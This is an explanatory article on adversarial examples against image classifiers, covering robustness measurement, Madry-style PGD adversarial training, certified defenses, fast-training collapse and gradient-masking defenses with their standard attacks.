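# Adversarial training as a defense against adversarial examples, and why many claimed improvements on it failed

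## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Adversarial training, the standard defense, trains the model on such altered inputs along with, or instead of, the originals. Researchers have proposed many other defenses and many refinements of this one, but their record is poor. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers that propose a defense turn out to be wrong soon after they appear, and they blamed this largely on how hard it is to test a defense properly.

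An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the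 loss, and how steeply the loss would rise. The attacker then changes the pixels in that direction.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The image classifier AlexNet labeled one set of pictures correctly but labeled all the altered versions "ostrich". Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently fooled simpler classifiers in much the same way (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

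These changes cause far more errors than random noise of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool one small network and tested them on a second network with a different layout. The average change was 0.065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the second network misread 20.3% of the digits. It misread none when the digits were altered with random noise of size 0.1, and 5% with noise of size 0.3. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and a direction that works on one network often works on another.

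### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, no experiment could contradict the claim.

An attacker's goal can be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and defense, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker has none of this and can at most send queries, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported that their adversarially trained network was 46% accurate against a white-box attacker and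 more than 64% accurate against examples built on other models. Researchers normally test against the white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the design.

The limit on the change needs a way to measure distance. Two are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of ε lets the attacker move every value in the image, each by at most ε.
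- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the attacker spend a lot on a few pixels or a little on many.

Most results in this field come from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. The usual limit is ℓ∞ = 8/255, which means that each value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A value of 128, for example, can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The change shows, if at all, as a faint grain over the picture, and the object is still easy to recognize.

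*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Results under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits are therefore not interchangeable.

Neither limit describes a real attacker very well. Someone who wants to fool a camera can tilt the object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues still defend the convention because the limits are precise and because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. However, a model that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail against such an attacker.

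### Why tiny changes add up

Why should a 3% change matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Say it answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. An attacker who adds a change δᵢ to each pixel value moves the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. With every δᵢ between −ε and +ε, the most that any one term can take off the score is ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker gets exactly that by pushing the pixel the full distance against the sign of its weight. Nothing stops the attacker from doing this to every pixel at once. The total shift is

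ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, one for each pixel value in the image. If the weights each have magnitude 0.02, with mixed signs, and a cat picture scores +1.5, shifting one pixel value by 8/255 changes the score by only about 0.0006. Shifting all 3,072 by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 1.93, to −0.43, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. Random noise of the same size does almost no harm because its effects mostly cancel. If each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the score typically changes by about 0.035, some 55 times less than under the attack. That factor is the square root of the number of pixel values, so the gap is wider for larger images.

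A neural network isn't linear, but over short distances it behaves roughly as if it were. For a small change δ, the loss L is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

where the g's make up the gradient with respect to the input. This is the same sum as before with g in place of w, so the best move is also the same, except that the attacker now wants the total to rise:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

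Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient, and on a linear classifier with two classes it gives exactly the worst possible change. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The limit was 0.25, far above 8/255, which is reasonable for digits because almost every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. A neural network for all ten digits misread 89.4% of its altered inputs. Training the same kind of network on digits with random noise added hardly helped, and it still misread between 86% and 90% of altered inputs.

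On a neural network, FGSM is only an approximation, because the gradient may change over the course of a full-length step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

### Two bounds on one number

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change the threat model allows. Testing every change is impossible in practice, because the number of distinct 8-bit images within 8/255 of a typical CIFAR-10 image has about 3,780 digits. There is no known general shortcut either. Brau and colleagues note that the exact check is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type, and that the computation it requires can grow explosively with network size.

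Researchers measure robustness by running an attack and counting the test images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model gets 8,500 of 10,000 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 3,500 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 50%. This count doesn't distinguish images that have no adversarial example within the limit from images that have one the attack missed, so the true figure is 50% or lower. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack gives a lower and more accurate bound, so a defense tested only against a weak attack can look more robust than it is.

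A certified defense proves, for individual images, that no change within the limit can alter the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and proven stable. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because the proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe.

The best-known certified defense is randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier, feed it many copies of the image with different random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and return the class that wins the vote. If the top class wins with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change of ℓ2 length less than

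R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the outcome. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With only two classes the formula reduces to σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), so at σ = 0.25 a guarantee out to length 0.5 needs the top class to win 97.7% of the votes. The reasoning is geometric. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and for a short move the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can only shift by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes, and even that one keeps its majority for any move shorter than R.

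These guarantees are limited and take a lot of computation to produce. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% for perturbations up to length 0.5. For perturbations up to length 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Each guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the probabilities come from sampling. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

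Other methods do better for ℓ∞ limits. One is to build a network whose scores provably can't change faster than a known rate L as the input changes. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin m, an attacker has to change the input by at least m/(2L) to close the gap, since one score can fall and the other rise at a rate of at most L each.

A model's true robust accuracy lies between the lower bound given by a proof and the upper bound given by an attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both bounds in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* for two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, for the upper bound.

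| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained to be provable | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's true robust accuracy is known to within one point, while the first's could in principle be anything up to 41.99%. The first network's certified accuracy of zero is not evidence of weakness, because the proof software ran out of time on each of the ten images tried. But making the second network provable lowered its clean accuracy by twenty points, and the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, from a network with a built-in limit on its rate of change, was only 40.39%. This loss of accuracy explains why most defenses are reported with an attack result and no proof.

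### Refuting a claim and supporting one

One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, even after many others have failed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) explains that what counts as a successful attack depends on the claim being tested. A certificate covers one particular image, so a single counterexample within the certified distance refutes it. A reported robust accuracy of 50% already means that the model fails on half the test images, so one more adversarial example doesn't refute it. An attack would have to bring accuracy over the whole test set clearly below 50%.

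They also object that an average hides the weakest cases. They gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, choosing images that were already borderline for a network, and then ran adversarial training as usual. Changes within 8/255 restored the original label for 91.10% of the mislabeled images that the network had learned, while a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. The gap is partly due to the experiment's design, because the attack was pushing borderline images back toward their correct class, but it shows how much a subgroup can differ from the average.

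### Defensive distillation

The first famous defense to fail was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network, recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image, and trained a second network of the same size to reproduce them. In both rounds they divided the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax, and they removed the division after training. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They explained that the gradients attackers rely on had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and they took this as a sign that the model had become smoother.

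Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the failure of attacks on distilled networks to a numerical problem. Training a network with its logits divided by 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed after training. An ordinary network might have a gap of 5 between its top two logits, which gives the runner-up a probability of just under 1%. In the distilled network the gap is 500, and the runner-up's probability is so small that a 32-bit number rounds it to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

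The fix was to divide the logits by T again while computing the gradient. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the attack still targets the same classifier. With that and two other small modifications, the attack produced the intended label for 96.4% of the digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network, though it was tuned for the distilled one. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported stronger attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every image tried, for both digits and CIFAR-10, whether the change was measured by ℓ∞, ℓ2 or the number of altered pixels.

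## How the adversarial training of Madry et al. works

Defensive distillation left the adversarial examples in place and only made them harder to find. Mądry and colleagues began instead with a formula for what a robust network should achieve, and derived both an attack and a training method from it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. They looked for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has made the worst change the threat model allows:

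min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their correct labels y, and S is the set of permitted changes, for example every δ that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss the most, and the outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

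If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no attack within the limit can succeed. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum loss, which nobody can compute for a large network. The method therefore depends on how close a practical attack gets to that maximum.

### The algorithm

The practical attack is PGD. (It raises the loss, so it is really gradient ascent, but the name stuck.) Training goes through the images in small batches and does the following with each batch:

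1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip the result. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid brightness range goes back to the edge of that range.
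5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels, and adjust the weights.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is, in symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ) )

where Π is the clipping, which mathematicians call a projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

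In this example, the pixel value is again 128, with limits at 120 and 136, and the random start moves it to 124. The gradient is positive for the first two steps, so the value goes to 126 and then 128. By now the other 3,071 values have moved as well, and the gradient for this one turns negative. The next four steps take it to 126, 124, 122 and 120. The seventh would take it to 118, but clipping returns it to 120. A single FGSM step in the direction of the first gradient would have put the value at 136, the opposite end of the range. PGD changed direction because it recomputed the gradient at each step.

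Each weight update uses only the altered images. The weights change after every batch, so each new attack targets the current network. Mądry and colleagues saw no need to restart the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

This method takes much more computation than ordinary training. Every gradient requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute how the loss depends on the input or the weights. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch, while seven-step PGD training needs eight, seven for the attack and one for the update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported that seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes, almost four days, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks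 Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) measured slowdowns of 7.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 times on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

### Does PGD come close to the worst case?

The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks within the permitted region, and PGD climbs one near its starting point. Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The runs on each image ended about as far apart as two random points in the region would be. They still reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers, although one would expect some peaks to be much higher than others.

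Madry et al. concluded that PGD finds changes about as bad as any gradient-based attack could find, and conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand all such attacks. They also admitted that their experiment can't rule out a few isolated points with a much higher loss.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) showed in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* how an attack can keep missing such points. For example, an input might be a single number with three possible classes, the first of which is correct. Within the limit, moving the number to the right raises the second class's score but never above the first's, while moving it to the left eventually makes the third class win. An attack that tries to raise the highest wrong score relative to the correct one will move toward whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point. Half of the random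 starts lead to the right and fail, so an attack with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. An attack that makes one attempt for each wrong class always succeeds.

Their attack, MultiTargeted, does this. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts while using only one start per wrong class. So the 100,000 clustered losses show that PGD gives consistent results, but not that it finds the worst case. How much it misses has to be measured, and for this network it was less than two percentage points.

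### Danskin's theorem

Even if the attack were perfect, it would not be obvious why step 6 of the algorithm should reduce the worst-case loss, which is the goal of the outer problem. The worst change to an image depends on the weights, so it changes when the weights do, but step 6 treats the altered image as fixed.

Mądry and colleagues appealed to a result from optimization theory known as Danskin's theorem. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. Suppose that the permitted set is closed and bounded, and that the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights which varies continuously. If exactly one change δ* reaches the maximum, then

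gradient of φ at θ = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

Intuitively, a small change in the weights may shift the peak of the loss a little, but the loss is almost flat near its peak, so the shift hardly affects the peak's height. One can therefore find the worst altered image, hold it fixed, and train on it as on any other image.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. The common ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero and the loss has no gradient there. Mądry and colleagues replied that training almost never lands on such a point. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local peak, which may not be the highest one. They answered that the theorem still holds for a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest, so the update at least reduces the loss on the adversarial example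 PGD found. This guarantee is much weaker than the original, since the loss at a worse point elsewhere could go up. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on the good results in practice.

A poor solution to the inner problem can stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example in which the attacker has to maximize the square of max(x′, 0) for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat at zero for every negative x′, and an attack that stops at a point there can produce a weight update of zero.

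Latorre et al. (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found an error in the argument. Mądry et al. had derived a corollary from the theorem, stating that the gradient at any worst-case change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre et al. gave a counterexample where moving in that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the step.

The trouble arises when two alterations of an image tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both currently zero, and the tied alterations have losses 1 + a and 1 − 2a + b. An update based on the first alteration alone lowers a, say by 0.1. That reduces the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.2, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering a by 0.01 and b by 0.1 would have reduced both losses. The theorem covers ties, but its formula then involves all the tied alterations,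 and PGD training uses only one.

Latorre et al. also proposed a method that computes a correct direction, and on CIFAR-10 it made networks robust faster early in training. But they acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a common way of rescaling values between layers), and that current theory can't explain why. The evidence for PGD training is therefore mostly experimental. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training, and the finished networks withstood attacks they had not trained on.

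### Network size and the failure of FGSM training

A robust network needs a boundary that separates the boxes of permitted changes around the points. This boundary can be much more complicated than one that separates only the points, so Mądry and colleagues expected robustness to require larger networks. They tested this by training networks of different sizes on ordinary images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide.

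| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the wider network had 7.9 points more clean accuracy than the standard one but only 2.1 points more robust accuracy. Its main benefit was a smaller loss of clean accuracy. PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 13 points in the standard network and 8 in the wide one.

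On MNIST, Madry et al. started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that learned to classify digits well from ordinary images learned nothing useful from PGD examples and gave the same answer for every image. Apparently they couldn't represent a boundary that was both accurate and robust, while a constant answer is robust because no attacker can change it.

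The rows for FGSM training show a different failure. Both networks classified FGSM examples better than clean images, but PGD fooled them on every test image. FGSM computes its change from the correct label in one step, and the changes vary so little that a network can learn to recognize them. This does less harm at small values of ε, where the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same examples. At 8/255 the two attacks find different examples, and testing with FGSM alone would have given 95% robust accuracy for a network whose true robust accuracy was zero.

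PGD training worked best on MNIST. Madry et al. limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and used 40 attack steps of 0.01 during training. The network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. When they examined the weights, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and that each of these compared single pixels with a threshold. A threshold can remove small changes from black-and-white digits, but it is less clear that it can do so for color photographs. They also built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image.

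Madry et al. called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the network's accuracy under attack was close to 100% on its training images but 46% on the test images. Training had solved the min-max problem for the training images, but the solution did not generalize to new ones.

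### Free and fast adversarial training

The eightfold increase in computation led other researchers to look for shortcuts. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. Their "free" adversarial training uses these gradients to update the weights and take a full-size attack step on the image. It repeats this m times on each batch so that the attack has several steps to develop, and divides the number of passes through the data by m to keep the total computation the same. Each batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

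With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training. The network was 46.33% accurate under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, slightly better than the 45.53% measured for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical for smaller laboratories. Two earlier efforts had used 53 and 128 GPUs, while free training produced an ImageNet network with 40% accuracy under PGD in two days on four GPUs.

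In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM, which had failed badly before, and added a random start. Their method shifts each pixel value by a random amount within the limit, takes one FGSM step of 10/255, clips the total change to 8/255 and updates the weights. This takes two forward-backward passes per batch instead of eight. After 12 minutes of training on CIFAR-10, the network kept 46.06% accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, 50 steps and 10 restarts.

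Wong and colleagues reported reaching 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, where Mądry and colleagues had needed about 80 hours. They trained with FGSM, but most of the speedup came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a schedule that raises the learning rate and then lowers it again, which cuts the number of passes through the data. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17 minutes and 50.69% in 69 minutes, the latter well above anything the single-step method achieved. Using a single step therefore made training roughly three times faster but lowered robust accuracy by a few points.

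### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast training also tended to collapse suddenly in the middle of training. When Wong and colleagues left out the random start, or raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD ended at 0.00%, while clean accuracy stayed at 85% or 86%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Stopping just before the collapse preserved some robustness, with accuracy under PGD of about 39% to 40%, but clean accuracy was only 71%.

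Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the accuracy of an FGSM-trained network under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the limit around it. Within a single pass, the cosine of the angle between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which means they went from pointing in nearly the same direction to being nearly unrelated.

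The collapse happens because FGSM finds the worst change only if the gradient stays roughly constant throughout the permitted region. Early in training it does, so FGSM examples raise the loss nearly as much as PGD examples do, and the network becomes robust. Later, training lowers the loss in an easier way, by bending the loss surface so sharply that a single step from the image lands on a harmless point. FGSM then stops producing adversarial examples, so the training loss is very low, and nothing in the procedure corrects the problem.

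Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a very simple network with one convolutional layer and four filters. They found that one of the filters had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero restored the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In the deeper network, they could not find any individual filters that caused the collapse.

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it exposes the network to more varied changes, since plain FGSM always pushes every pixel to the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD examples to the limit in the same way, and accuracy barely changed, at 50.64% against 50.48% for normal PGD training. They proposed that the random start helps because, after clipping, it makes the average change shorter, about as long as changing every pixel by 7/255. In support of this, plain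 FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% without a random start, against 45.60% for FGSM with one.

A shorter change only raises the limit at which training fails. At a limit of 10/255, networks trained with the random start also fell to 0%, and free training and two-step PGD collapsed at even larger limits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but it makes FGSM training about three times slower, while seven-step PGD is only four times slower than FGSM training by the count of passes.

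Later work has found remedies that need less computation but has not settled on a cause. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes one, N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise and omits the clipping. This tends to make the changes longer, which fits poorly with the idea that their length alone causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that when a network collapses, it almost completely loses the features that several classes share. It also distinguishes the collapse from robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on test images that affects PGD training too. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted signal that a network learns to respond to regardless of the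 rest of the image. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still lists the collapse as a central obstacle to fast training and PGD training as the de facto standard.

### The released network under stronger attacks

Madry and colleagues published their networks and invited others to attack them. The CIFAR-10 challenge had two networks, one public from the start and one initially secret. Others have since attacked them with far more computation than the original 20-step test used.

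| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 | Source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Shafahi and colleagues | 45.29% |
| MultiTargeted | Uesato and colleagues | 44.54% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | Gowal and colleagues | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted and PGD combined | Gowal and colleagues | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack | RobustBench | 44.04% |

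RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended networks. The rows don't all describe the same network. Gowal and colleagues used the formerly secret one of the two for these runs, which may explain differences of a few tenths of a point. Details of the attack matter about as much. Uesato and colleagues measured 47.04% with their own 20-step attack, higher than the original figure, before the MultiTargeted attack lowered it to 44.54%.

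The overall drop is under two points, and the two lowest figures, which come from differently built attacks, differ by the equivalent of one test image. That agreement suggests that any remaining adversarial examples are hard to find by any known method, though it doesn't prove that the true robust accuracy is 44%. The MNIST network held up similarly well. Gowal and colleagues reduced the secret version's accuracy to 88.18% by combining several attacks, one of which used 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each.

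The methods that need less computation lost more accuracy under AutoAttack. Shafahi and colleagues had measured free training slightly ahead of Mądry's network under PGD, but under AutoAttack their network has 41.47% accuracy, 2.6 points below Mądry's. Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network has 43.21%, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's has 43.93%.

At the time, few defenses lost only a little accuracy under better attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a group of published defenses in 2018, and adversarial training with PGD was among the few they didn't break. Researchers could trust its reported accuracy under attack, so it became the baseline that new defenses had to beat.

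The original training run left room for improvement. Uesato and colleagues repeated the training with a larger network and a slightly more efficient attack, and got 47.10% under MultiTargeted instead of 44.54%. With a better learning-rate schedule, Wong and colleagues got more than 50% under PGD from a much smaller network. A new defense's gain of a few points over the 2018 figure may therefore come entirely from such settings, unless its developers also retrained the baseline with the same care.

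## Defenses that hide gradients

A defense can keep its accuracy under attack because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist within the perturbation limit. Researchers call this gradient masking when it happens because the model has no gradients that help an attacker. Defensive distillation was an early case, and networks trained on FGSM examples learn to mask their gradients without being designed to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable. It described three kinds, presented a way around each, and tested these attacks on nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

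### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative. Rounding is the simplest such step. Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. The defense rounds each to the nearest tenth, which gives r₁ and r₂, and then computes

score = 2r₁ − 3r₂ + 0.1

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The image (0.62, 0.33) rounds to (0.6, 0.3) and scores 0.4, so the classifier labels it "cat". Suppose the attacker may change each value by up to 0.08. Moving x₁ from 0.62 to 0.621 has no effect, because it still rounds to 0.6, and neither does a tiny change to x₂. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and PGD never moves. A random start helps only if it lands on an adversarial example, which has a probability of about 2% here and would be far less likely in an image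 with thousands of values.

To get around this, the attacker still rounds the image when computing the score, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. This treats the derivative of rounding as 1, so the gradient becomes (2, −3). To lower the score, the attacker decreases x₁ and increases x₂. One step of 0.04 leads to (0.58, 0.37), which rounds to (0.6, 0.4) and scores 0.1. A second step leads to (0.54, 0.41), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4) and scores −0.1, so the classifier now labels the image "dog".

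Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If f is the classifier and g is a preprocessing step that changes images only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, then

gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

If g is not close to the identity, the attacker looks for a smooth function that resembles g and uses its derivative. The substitute replaces g only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used a substitute on the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defense and became many times less effective against another. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient.

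Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, shatters gradients in much the same way as rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that fills up like a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. This was meant to stop the network from behaving linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Buckman and colleagues wrote an attack for these encoded inputs and measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

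Rounding also occurs in quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision to save memory rather than to defend against attacks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same false sense of security in these networks. An attacker can build adversarial examples on a full-precision copy, whose gradients are intact, and use them against the quantized network.

### Stochastic gradients

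Some defenses randomly change the image or the network each time they classify an image, so a gradient computed for one random choice may be of little use for the next. Xie and colleagues, for example, enlarged images of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and placed them at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position.

The remedy is to attack the average over all random choices, a method known as expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation, then

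gradient of E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ gradient of f(t(x)) ]

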